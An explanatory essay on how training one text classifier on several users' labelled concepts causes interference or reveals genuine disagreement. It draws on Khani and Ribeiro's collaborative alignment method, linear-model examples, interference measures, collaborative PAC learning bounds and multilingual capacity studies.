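# Training one classifier on many users' concepts: interference, disagreement and how to tell them apart

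## What it means to train one classifier on several people's concepts

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list. An email filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a sentiment classifier returns "positive", "negative" or "neutral" according to the attitude the writer expresses. Developers usually collect texts, ask people to give each one the right label, and run a learning algorithm to find a function that reproduces those labels and also works on new texts, rather than writing the rules by hand. The labelled texts are the training data, and their labels are the training labels.

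In many projects, several people decide what the right labels are. Each adds examples to the same classifier to teach it their own concept, and one person's examples can worsen its answers on another's texts. Some of these problems are learning errors, which well-chosen extra labels will fix. Others are disagreements, where two people want different answers for the same text, which more labels can't resolve. The two look similar at first because in both cases the classifier gives an answer that somebody dislikes.

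### Labels, users and concepts

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, work through a classifier small enough to check by hand. It is trained on five phrases from film reviews, three negative and two positive. For a new phrase, the algorithm takes each class's share of the training phrases, multiplies it by a figure for each word based on how often that word occurred in the class, and returns the class with the larger product. It classifies "predictable with no fun" as negative, with a product of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ against 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive. "Fun" favours positive, because the one training phrase containing it was positive, but "predictable" and "no" outweigh it. The program works only from these counts, with no information about what the words mean. Current classifiers are mostly neural networks, which take account of word order and context and start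 from a general model of the language, but they too learn from the examples which features go with which label.

A classifier can therefore mislabel a harmless sentence because it contains a word that appears mostly in hostile ones. In 2017 Google apologised because its commercial sentiment analyser, which scored texts from −1 to 1, rated being a Jew and being a homosexual as negative, as Matsakis reported in *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased*. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from Google's Jigsaw unit, traced a similar fault in a toxic-comment classifier to its training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and early versions of the model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites studies from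 2020 to 2025 that found the same kind of problem in large language models, which disproportionately associated Islam with violence and terrorism.

Someone who objects to such an answer can add examples that correct it. Here, a *user* is a person or group whose labels the classifier should follow, unlike a hired annotator, who labels texts according to someone else's instructions. A *concept* is a set of inputs together with the labels one user wants for them. For example, a user's concept might be that mentioning a religion is neutral in sentiment, so "I'm Muslim" should be labeled neutral. Concepts don't have to involve sensitive topics. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a user might want to teach the rule by which "All cats like tuna" entails "All small cats like tuna".

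The *base data* are the original training set, before any user has added a concept. For a sentiment classifier, they might be film reviews. The *global model* is the single classifier that developers train on the base data and every user's labels together, and then deploy. A *local model* is a small classifier trained only on one concept's labels. It can't be relied on outside that concept, but it takes little compute to run, and developers can use it in place of the user to check the global model's answers.

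### When one concept breaks another

Suppose a user finds that the global model scores "I'm Muslim" as negative. She writes many neutral sentences containing religious words, labels them neutral, and adds them to the training data. After retraining, the model scores "I'm Muslim" as neutral, but it also scores "I love Islam" as neutral. This breaks the concept of another user, who had already taught the model that "love X" is positive.

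The example comes from Khani and Ribeiro's 2023 conference paper, *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*. The user's sentences fit the rule she had in mind, that a religion contributes no sentiment of its own, but they fit the rule "any sentence with a religious word is neutral" just as well. The second rule relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that fits the training labels but is not what the user meant. Her data contained no sentence on which the two rules give different answers, so nothing in training penalised the wrong one.

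Yet the two users don't disagree. She would presumably label "I love Islam" positive, because "love" expresses an attitude whatever its object. A function that returns neutral for "I'm Muslim" and positive for "I love Islam" satisfies both of them. This is *interference*, where training on one concept makes the classifier worse on another even though one function could satisfy both. More labels can fix it, provided they are for sentences where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers.

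Interference can happen even when everyone has the same values. A model trained on many pairs like "All cats like tuna" and "All small cats like tuna", where the first entails the second, may learn to treat any step from the general to the specific as valid. It will then wrongly label "Some cats like tuna" as entailing "Some small cats like tuna", though the cats that like tuna may all be large. The correct label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and one person working alone could cause this interference with two batches of examples.

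Adding examples does not always produce a shortcut. To repair the toxicity classifier, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, to 127,820 labelled comments. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences about identity groups. Half of these were toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group, so a model that had only learned to treat identity words as harmless would have done badly. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random non-toxic one. It rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the artificial sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead lowered the AUC on the artificial sentences to 0.946, so the choice of examples mattered and not just their number. The gain was small, though, and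 the experiment involved one team correcting one fault, with no second user whose concept the new passages might have broken.

### When two users want different answers

*A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) gives "Supreme court judges in favor of gay marriage" as an example of a sentence that people find hard to label. A supporter of gay marriage may call it positive, while an opponent may call it negative. If both use one classifier to tell good news from bad, they have a *literal disagreement*, meaning that they want different labels for the same input. A classifier that returns one label per sentence must give one of them the wrong label here, and more examples from each won't resolve the conflict.

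The sentence about Islam could also be a case of disagreement. Suppose the first user says that "I love Islam" should be neutral too, because she wants professions of faith kept out of sentiment scores altogether. Then the model has learned what she meant, and she and the second user disagree about that sentence. The training data and the model's output are the same as before. Only her answer is different, and nobody can learn it by inspecting the model. A practical test is to have both users label the same input and compare their labels.

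That test can still mislead, because mistakes and unclear instructions look like both kinds of conflict. A tired user who marks "I love Islam" neutral by mistake appears to disagree with the other user, and if the label goes into the training data, it also makes the model's answers on similar sentences worse, much as interference would. To make instructions clearer, Mohammad proposes asking labellers what kind of language the speaker uses, regardless of their own view of the event. Under that question, "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is positive for German supporters too, because of the "Yay!". This resolves the conflict if both sides only wanted to know the writer's mood, but if they wanted the classifier to pick out good news for their own team, it replaces the concepts they wanted with a different one.

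Such false conflicts can be common. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, initially gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the items on which they differed. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that problems that look the same in the labels often need different remedies, and retraining that might help a careless labeller won't fix a vague guideline or resolve a clash of values.

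### The formal goal and its single true function

Khani and Ribeiro developed their method at Microsoft and called it CoDev in their May 2023 preprint, *Collaborative Development of NLP models*. The NeurIPS 2023 version calls it CoAlign and has "Alignment" in the title, though Microsoft's own page lists the conference paper under the preprint's title. In both versions, the method trains a local model for each concept and asks users to label inputs on which the local and global models differ. The preprint mentions literal disagreement only among its limitations, while the conference paper presents it alongside interference in the description of the method.

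The formal set-up did not change. There are k users, each with one concept. Concept i has a probability distribution Pᵢ over inputs, which might put all its weight on sentences containing religious words, and P₀ is the distribution of the base data. A function f gives the true label f(x) of every input x, and the global model f̂ tries to approximate it. The aim is to choose f̂ so as to minimise

(1 / (k + 1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ E_{x∼Pᵢ} [ f̂(x) ≠ f(x) ]

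The bracket equals 1 when the model's label differs from the true one and 0 when it matches. Its expected value under Pᵢ is the model's error rate on concept i, and the whole expression is the average of k + 1 error rates, one for the base data and one for each concept. Users cannot list everything their concept covers. Khani and Ribeiro assume only that users can supply a few examples, recognise whether an input belongs to the concept, and label it with f(x).

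A plain average gives a narrow concept as much weight as the entire base distribution, which protects users with unusual concerns, but it can also hide interference. In an invented example with the two users above, the error rates before the first user adds her sentences are 5% on the base data, 40% on her concept and 5% on his, an average of about 17%. Afterwards they are 5%, 2% and 25%, an average of about 11%. The model has improved by the formal goal, even though the second user's error rate has risen fivefold. Minimizing the average is still the right goal when one function can satisfy everybody, because every error rate can then in principle reach zero. Until that happens, a developer has to check each concept's error separately.

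The function f has no index for the user, so an input that belongs to two concepts still has one true label. If the two users label it differently, at least one of them is mistaken by definition. The set-up thus rules out literal disagreement before training starts, and Khani and Ribeiro acknowledge that they assume a single true function and deal only with interference. The set-up also rules out user error, because a user who always supplies f(x) never slips or misreads an instruction. A single f is hard to dispute for an inference rule about cats. It is much less natural for sentiment and toxicity, the tasks in the paper's own pilot study, where Khani and Ribeiro acknowledge in a footnote that different users may find different labels acceptable for the same sentence. The conference paper adds that the method can reveal literal disagreements, and leaves their resolution to discussion, voting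 or a model that reflects several perspectives.

When users can disagree, each user i has their own function fᵢ, which replaces f in the formula. For the court ruling, f₁(x) is positive and f₂(x) is negative. The model gives a single answer, which must be wrong under one of these functions, so the average error has a minimum above zero that training cannot lower.

Dataset builders have long worked with the single f. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that they traditionally assumed one correct label per item and treated disagreement among annotators as noise, and that researchers increasingly question this practice. The assumption affects what the labels appear to show. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses annotation errors in natural language inference with and without it. When one shared truth was assumed, ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to have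 a wrong label, but this link is partly circular because ambiguity was measured from the annotation patterns themselves. When each annotator's own later judgement was the standard, disagreement reflected stable tendencies of the annotators more than the difficulty of the items. This second result is evidence against the idea that more or better data would remove the disagreement.

Toxicity and content moderation are the usual settings for these conflicts. Dixon and colleagues used labels from annotators who judged whether a comment was "likely to make you leave a discussion", and the answer depends on the annotator. The same difficulty arises when people label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, or when they create preference data by choosing the better of two AI-generated answers.

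## How one user's labels disturb another's, and how extra labels repair it

A classifier stores what it has learned in one set of numbers, its *weights*, and every user's labels adjust the same set. A neural network usually has far more weights than its users have labels, so many functions fit all the labels and differ only on other inputs. Training produces one of these functions, usually a simple one, which determines the answers on unlabelled inputs even though nobody has checked them. When a second user adds labels, a different function may become the simplest fit. The classifier then gives new answers on the first user's unlabelled inputs, even though it still reproduces every label she gave.

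### A model with three weights

Khani and Ribeiro show the effect in a model with only three weights. Each input is a list of three numbers, x = [x₁, x₂, x₃], and the model's answer is a weighted sum of them:

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃

Each label is a number, such as a sentiment score, rather than a category. One true set of weights, θ*, produces all the labels without error.

A user's concept covers the inputs in which x₁ = x₂. She has labelled one of them, [1, 1, 0], with the value 2. Her label requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 but doesn't constrain θ₃, so the weights [2, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 50] would both fit. Khani and Ribeiro assume that the local and global models both use the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃². For her label, the weights are then [1, 1, 0]. The third weight is zero only because her data didn't require another value.

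Ordinary training of a linear model behaves this way. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, shows that gradient descent on the squared error converges to the fit nearest the starting weights, which is the minimum-norm fit if they start at zero. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction outside the span of those inputs. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, had already used this property to explain how models fill in directions absent from their training data.

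Now add the base data, which here consist of one input, [0, 1, 1], also labelled 2. The global model has to satisfy two equations:

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2
θ₂ + θ₃ = 2

The minimum-norm solution is a combination of the two labelled inputs, a[1, 1, 0] + b[0, 1, 1] = [a, a + b, b]. Substituting it into the equations gives 2a + b = 2 and a + 2b = 2, so a = b = 2/3 and the weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. The second feature occurs in both labelled inputs and gets the largest weight, while the third gets some of the credit for the base label.

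The global model still outputs 2 for the example the user labelled, so she would find nothing wrong if she rechecked only that example. But [0, 0, 1] also belongs to her concept, since its first two features are equal, and there the global model outputs 2/3 while her local model outputs 0. For any input [t, t, s] in the concept, the local model outputs 2t and the global model outputs 2t + (2/3)s.

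Suppose she labels [0, 0, 1] as 0. This adds a third equation, θ₃ = 0, and the other two then give θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ = 0. The new weights, [0, 2, 0], give 2t on every input [t, t, s], as the local model does.

| Labels used in training | Weights | Answer on [1, 1, 0] | Answer on [0, 1, 1] | Answer on [0, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only (local model) | [1, 1, 0] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept and base data | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
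| Concept, base data and the extra label | [0, 2, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three independent equations determine three weights, so [0, 2, 0] must also be the true function. The local model has different weights, but it still gives correct answers inside the concept, where x₁ = x₂ and only the sum of the first two weights matters. Outside the concept it gives wrong answers, such as 1 on the base input.

The repair needs a labelled input that belongs to the concept and has the third feature present. Labelling [0, 0, 1] as 0 worked for this reason, and labelling [1, 1, 1] as 2 would have worked as well, because it also forces θ₃ to zero. Labelling [2, 2, 0] as 4 would have changed nothing, because the global model already output 4 for that input. In the earlier religion example, the useful sentences similarly combined a religious word with a word of praise or blame.

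### The same disturbance as a gradient step

Gradient descent computes how the loss, a measure of error, changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Let the loss on the base input be half the squared error, ½(θ·x − 2)², with x = [0, 1, 1]. Its gradient is (θ·x − 2)x. If training starts from the user's local fit, [1, 1, 0], the answer on the base input is 1, so the gradient is −[0, 1, 1]. A step of size η (eta, the learning rate) in the opposite direction gives

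θ′ = [1, 1, 0] + η[0, 1, 1] = [1, 1 + η, η]

The answer on the user's labelled input moves from 2 to 2 + η, and the answer on [0, 0, 1] moves from 0 to η. If training continues on both labels, her label returns the answer on [1, 1, 0] to 2. It can't change θ₃, because the gradient from her label is always a multiple of [1, 1, 0], whose third entry is zero. Training therefore ends at [2/3, 4/3, 2/3], as before.

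The general rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) sets out for any two examples, tasks or whole datasets A and B. After a step of size η on B, the loss on A changes by approximately

L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

When the two gradients have a negative dot product, the step that lowers the loss on B raises the loss on A. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define a positive product as transfer and a negative one as interference. They also point out that both need shared weights. A developer who prevents interference by separating the weights entirely therefore also gives up what one user's labels could have taught the model about another's inputs.

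Their definition is wider than the one used here, which also requires that one function could satisfy both users. If two users give the same input different labels and the model's answer lies between them, the users' gradients also point in opposite directions. So the sign isn't enough to tell whether more labels would help.

For neural classifiers, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. In the form that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives, training on an input x with label y changes the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers on another input x′ by approximately

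−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores on x, so it is large when the model's prediction is far from the label. K, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much the weights that affect the scores on x also affect those on x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In the three-weight model, A drops out, K is the dot product x′·x, and G is −1. Both [1, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] have a dot product of 1 with the base input, so both answers shift by η. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of a model's reply, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, which complicates the analysis.

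The dot-product rule can miss harm to a label that the model already fits, as the example shows. At [1, 1, 0] the model fits the user's label perfectly, so the gradient of her loss is zero and the rule predicts no change. Her loss actually rises from 0 to η²/2 because of the second-order term, which the rule leaves out. A well-trained concept is always close to such a point, so the rule is least informative about the concepts that interference could damage most.

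Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, keep both terms. If later training moves the weights by δ, the loss on the earlier task changes by exactly

∇L_A · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's second derivatives along the way from the old weights to the new. Even a small move can do damage if it runs in a direction in which the earlier loss curves steeply.

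Their experiment used reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for a model's outputs instead of labels, to teach a language model coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. In a separate run on all four subjects at once, the full gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles throughout, so the dot product was little help in predicting interference. The neurons each subject uses may partly explain this. The neurons that training changed most hardly overlapped between subjects (less than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), but those most active on mathematics overlapped considerably with those most active on question answering (0.515).

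Briefly training on mathematics again brought the score back to 66.04, with limited changes in the other subjects. Most of the loss was therefore interference as defined here, because one set of weights could do nearly as well on mathematics as before and keep its performance on the other subjects. The subjects stood in for users in this experiment, and no two subjects required different answers to the same question.

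Other work also suggests that gradients are an unreliable measure of harm. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared the angle between two tasks' gradients with the actual effect of one joint training step. It found only a weak relation, and harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that one example's influence on another can change sign as a network passes through stages of learning, and confirmed this in a toy model. The dot product explains how a disturbance starts, but a developer has to look at the classifier's answers to find out whether it has become worse at a concept.

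### How many extra labels the repair takes

One label was enough for the three-weight model. Khani and Ribeiro prove two upper bounds for linear models of any size. Both are counts of *directions*, independent ways in which inputs can vary. Let Sᵢ be the smallest subspace that contains every input in concept i. Within Sᵢ, Oᵢ contains the directions that the user's labelled inputs cover, and Uᵢ contains the rest. O₀ is the space that the labelled base data cover.

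Proposition 1 concerns one concept and the base data. It assumes that the user's unlabelled directions have no effect on the true answer, formally that the projection of θ* onto Uᵢ is zero. The local and global models can then disagree at most this many times, with the user adding a label each time:

dim( proj_{O₀}( Uᵢ ∩ (Uᵢ ∩ O₀)^⊥ ) )

The formula starts with the unlabelled directions of the concept, Uᵢ, and removes those that the base data already cover, since the global model has learned the right answer there. It then projects the rest onto the space of the base data and counts the independent directions that remain. An unlabelled direction at right angles to all the base data disappears in the projection. It needs no label, because the base data can't move the global model's answer away from zero in that direction.

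In the example, the user's unlabelled inputs lie along [0, 0, 1] and the base data along [0, 1, 1]. These lines share no direction, so the first step removes nothing. Projecting [0, 0, 1] onto [0, 1, 1] gives [0, ½, ½], which spans one dimension. The bound is therefore one label, which is how many the repair took. If the base input had been [0, 1, 0], also labelled 2, the projection would have been zero, and the joint fit would have been [0, 2, 0] from the start, with no disagreement to repair.

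With several users, a repair can cause new damage. The labels that restore one concept may disturb another, and the labels that restore that one may disturb the first again. Proposition 2 bounds the total. If no user's unlabelled directions affect the true answer, the number of times anyone has to add data because of interference is at most

Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dim( proj_{S₋ᵢ}( Uᵢ ∩ (Uᵢ ∩ O_{0:k})^⊥ ) )

Here O_{0:k} is the space covered by the base data and all users' labels, and S₋ᵢ is the space spanned by the base data's inputs and every concept except i. The projection now includes the other users' unlabelled directions, because those users may label them later and create a new conflict. The users must eventually stop disturbing each other, because each repair covers a direction that no label had covered before, and the number of such directions is finite.

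The formula also shows how users can save each other work. Suppose a second user's concept contains [0, 0, 1] and he has already labelled it 0. The first user's only unlabelled direction then lies in O_{0:k}, so her term in the sum is zero. His label has already repaired her concept, and she doesn't need to add it herself.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **The model is linear.** In a linear model, a label fixes the effect of its direction everywhere. A neural network can treat the same word differently in different sentences, so a correction to one phrase may not carry over to another. Khani and Ribeiro offer the analysis as a source of initial insight and call it limited.
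- **The labels contain no mistakes.** If the user had labelled [0, 0, 1] as 1 by accident, the fit would have been [1, 1, 1], with an error of s on every input [t, t, s] in her concept. *Deep learning* notes that classical theory guarantees that the simplest perfect fit approaches zero error as data accumulate when labels are exact, but that the same bounds never fall below a constant once labels are noisy. Such a fit can still work well with noisy labels, but the proof of it has to come from elsewhere.
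- **One true function fits every user.** If two users want different values for [0, 0, 1], the equations have no solution.
- **Unlabelled directions don't affect the answer.** This makes the local model correct throughout the concept, so that every disagreement is the global model's error. Early on, the local model is often the one that is wrong, and the labels that correct it are not part of the count.

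### When interference helps

If an unlabelled direction does matter, a disturbance can expose a mistake that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the true weights in the example are [1, 1, 1]. Both original labels are still correct, but the right answer for [0, 0, 1] is now 1. Before the base input arrives, a global model trained on the user's label alone is identical to her local model. Both output 0 for [0, 0, 1], so comparing them does not reveal the mistake. Khani and Ribeiro call this false agreement.

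The base label moves the global answer on [0, 0, 1] to 2/3. The models now differ, which is a reason to ask the user, and she gives the value 1. The three labels yield [1, 1, 1], the true function. Her label corrects an error in her own concept that she could not have noticed until someone else's data changed the global answer.

Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world in which bananas are the only yellow things. A user there can teach a model to recognise bananas reliably by colour alone. When another user introduces corn, which is also yellow, the model has to use some other feature, such as shape, and the first user's concept becomes more precise. Khani and Ribeiro add that merging the two users' training data isn't enough, because the model also needs examples from the boundary between the concepts. They think it unlikely that a shortcut which misleads both the global model and one local model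 will also fit every other user's concept. Their claim seems more plausible when users work on varied inputs than when they all collected their examples in the same way.

Khani and Ribeiro found both effects in experiments with a neural network that classified pairs of Quora questions as duplicates or not. For each pair of concepts, they trained one model on the original concept and another on both, then labelled 50 examples on which the models differed, setting aside any that were invalid or unclear.

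One pair of concepts was likely to conflict. The original concept was that a word can be replaced by the negation of its opposite, so "a positive person" means "a person who is not negative". The new one was that a modifier changes the question, so asking whether someone is a photographer differs from asking whether they are an accredited photographer. With data collected by AdaTest, an earlier debugging tool, adding the new concept made 24 correct answers on the original concept wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones. With data from Khani and Ribeiro's method, CoAlign, it made 7 wrong and corrected 5.

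The other pair of concepts was more compatible. One was that replacing a word with a synonym keeps the meaning, and the other was that "less X" means "more" of X's opposite. AdaTest's data broke 18 answers and fixed 18, while the data from the paper's own method broke 9 and fixed 20. These samples are small and include only examples on which the models differed, so they don't measure the overall error rate. They do show that teaching the same new concept can do much less harm when the labels are better chosen.

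### How the number of labels grows with the number of users

Propositions 1 and 2 count repairs in a linear model. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model for the more general problem of how many labels k users need altogether when one function can satisfy them all. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier has an error rate of at most ε. In the collaborative version, the error rate must be at most ε on every user's inputs. This is stricter than Khani and Ribeiro's formal goal, which averages the error rates.

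For one user, the number of labels required is at most of the order of

(1/ε) · ( d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) )

where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the permitted classifiers are. It is the largest number of inputs to which they can give every possible combination of labels. If every user supplies enough labels to learn the task alone, k users need k times as many. Blum and colleagues call the ratio to the one-user number the overhead, and show that it can be far smaller than k.

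The paper's simplest algorithm lets each user have a different classifier. It pools inputs from all k users and trains a classifier with an average error of at most ε/4. At least half of the users must then have an error of at most ε/2, since otherwise the average would be higher. The algorithm runs a small test on each user's inputs to find the users for whom the classifier is accurate enough, and they keep it. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining users and finishes after about log₂ k rounds. The overhead is proportional to ln k as long as there are not many more users than d.

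A single classifier for everyone is harder to obtain, because the one learned in a later round may be bad for users who left earlier. Blum and colleagues solved this by keeping all users in every round and taking a majority vote over the classifiers from all rounds, at an overhead of order (ln k)². Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, reduced it to ln k. After each round, they double the weight of every user with a high error, so that the next training sample contains more of that user's inputs. For any given user, at least 60% of the classifiers from all rounds are good, meaning that their error is at most ε/6. The vote can only be wrong on an input if at least half of all the classifiers are wrong, which requires at least a sixth of that user's good classifiers to be wrong. The error of the vote is therefore at most six times ε/6, which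 is ε.

*Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) independently reaches the same overhead and proves that no algorithm can in general do better than order ln k when k is at most polynomial in d.

The saving depends on using earlier results to choose later labels. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives a total of order dk/ε if the developer fixes the number of labels from each user in advance, and of order (d + k)/ε with about log k rounds of training, testing and collecting more labels. For 100 users, d = 1,000 and an error of 5%, this is 2,000,000 labels against 22,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Three rounds are enough for most of the saving, bringing the total down to about d√k/ε, or roughly 200,000. These figures are useful for comparing strategies but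 not for planning a budget, because d is very large for a large neural network and the omitted factors matter. The algorithms also need random inputs from each user's concept. Khani and Ribeiro's method has to search for useful inputs another way, because its users cannot supply random ones.

Label noise removes much of the advantage. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, keep the assumption that one function is best for everyone but let some labels be wrong. Without noise, a good classifier makes almost no mistakes on a user's labels, and a test of about 1/ε labels can confirm it. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the perfect classifier appears to be wrong 25% of the time. The test then has to tell an apparent error of 25% from one of 25% plus ε, which takes about 1/ε² labels, and Hanashiro and colleagues prove that every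 user needs such a test or enough labels to learn the task alone. The total becomes at least of order

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

With 100 users, d = 1,000 and an error of 5% above the unavoidable minimum, this comes to about 60,000 labels instead of 22,000, still far fewer than learning each task separately would take. At an error of 0.1%, a test takes as many labels as learning the task from scratch, and pooling labels no longer reduces the number the users need.

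## Conflicts that more labels do not remove

The label counts for collaborative learning assume that some permitted classifier can satisfy every user and that labels cover the inputs where the model needs them. When either assumption fails, a conflict may persist even as a developer adds labels. If the labels are correct but on the wrong inputs, labels on other inputs fix the problem. If the model is too small to hold every concept, a larger model fixes it. If users want different answers, someone has to decide whose answer to give.

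### Correct labels in the wrong places

A correct label can make a model worse. Three years before Khani and Ribeiro's analysis, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear models in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They wanted to explain why training an image classifier on slightly altered copies of the images, with the labels unchanged, makes it more resistant to such alterations but often less accurate on ordinary images.

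Their construction has three weights and uses the minimum-norm fit, as in the earlier example. The original training input is [0, 0, 1], which determines only the third weight. If the true weights are [2, 0, 1], the first fit is [0, 0, 1], which is wrong only in the first weight. Someone then adds the input [1, 1, 0] with its correct label, 2. The minimum-norm fit divides the 2 equally between the first two weights, giving [1, 1, 1]. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 1.

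Whether the model is worse overall depends on the inputs it will meet. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the first and second features, and assume that the features are uncorrelated. The mean squared error changes from 4λ₁ to λ₁ + λ₂, so it rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For other true weights with a positive sum θ₁ + θ₂, it rises when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

In a text classifier, this could happen when a user labels sentences in which a rare word always appears beside a common one. The model attributes part of the label to the common word, and then makes mistakes wherever that word occurs.

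Raghunathan and colleagues also give conditions under which extra data can't cause this harm. One is that the labelled inputs together cover every direction, as they would in the example if someone also labelled [0, 1, 0] as 0. The harm is therefore a form of interference. The image experiments fit this account, since the loss of accuracy on ordinary images shrank as the training set grew.

Another repair, robust self-training, needs no further labels from people. The original model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the new model learns to stay close to those labels while fitting the added data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without label noise, the new model's error on ordinary inputs is never higher than the original model's. A developer could similarly train a classifier to keep its old answers outside a new user's concept, although this would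 also preserve its old mistakes.

Khani and Liang showed that deleting the feature that causes the trouble, for example by hiding religious words from the classifier, can also raise the error. In their construction, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a third feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, adds no information. The only training example has z = [1, 0], s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the minimum-norm fit is [2, 0], which gives z₂ no weight. With s, the fit gives a weight of 1 to z₁ and 1 to s. Since s contains αz₂, the effective weight of z₂ is α. The true weight is 2, so deleting s increases the error on z₂ whenever α lies between 0 and 4.

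Balancing the data doesn't remove the risk. Dixon and colleagues tried to balance the toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity word, but Khani and Liang prove that no condition on how the unwanted feature and the labels occur together can guarantee that deleting the feature will help. When they removed such features from neural networks trained on toxic comments and on photographs of celebrities, average accuracy fell, and the effect was much larger for some groups than for others.

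### A model too small for every concept

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives each word a score and calls a text positive if the scores add up to more than zero. One user teaches it that "good" is positive and "not good" is negative, so "not" needs a negative score. Another user teaches it that "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive, so "not" needs a positive score. The users agree about all four phrases, but no set of word scores gives all four the right label. More labels can't fix this, but a model that can also score pairs of words can label all four correctly.

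Neural networks usually get gradually worse at each concept as more concepts share the same weights, rather than hitting such a sharp limit. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in multilingual models, where they call it the curse of multilinguality. Languages are a useful stand-in for users because the same text rarely belongs to two languages, so there is little literal disagreement that could be mistaken for interference.

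Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a small model, with 1.49 million weights, to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. He trained it on one to twelve languages and measured how much of the necessary correction it achieved in each. Averaged over ten of the languages, the figure was 31.6% when the model was trained on two languages and 19.1% when it was trained on all twelve, a relative fall of about 40%. Adding languages also added data, so he repeated the experiment with the total amount of data held constant, and the fall was about 52%. Results for the other two languages, Spanish and Italian, improved as languages were added, but in both the model always damaged more words than it corrected. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have avoided the decline.

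In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) varied the size of models that read text as images. With 86 million weights, a model trained only on English scored 78.7 on a set of English tasks, and one trained on sixteen languages scored 73.3. With 307 million weights, the sixteen-language model scored 79.6. The English-only model had four times as much English text to learn from, which may explain part of its lead over the small sixteen-language model. Comparing the models trained on four and on sixteen languages is cleaner because they had equal amounts of text per language. On the four languages they shared, the small sixteen-language model scored lower than the small four-language model on all five benchmarks. The large sixteen-language model scored higher than both on all five.

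The largest study fits a formula to this trade-off. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with between 10 million and 8 billion weights in a total of 774 experiments. They describe the loss on one language as

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text in that language, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of either can remove. They estimate φ at 0.11, so each added language uses up some capacity. They estimate ψ at −0.04, so each added language also slightly reduces the text that the others need. To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

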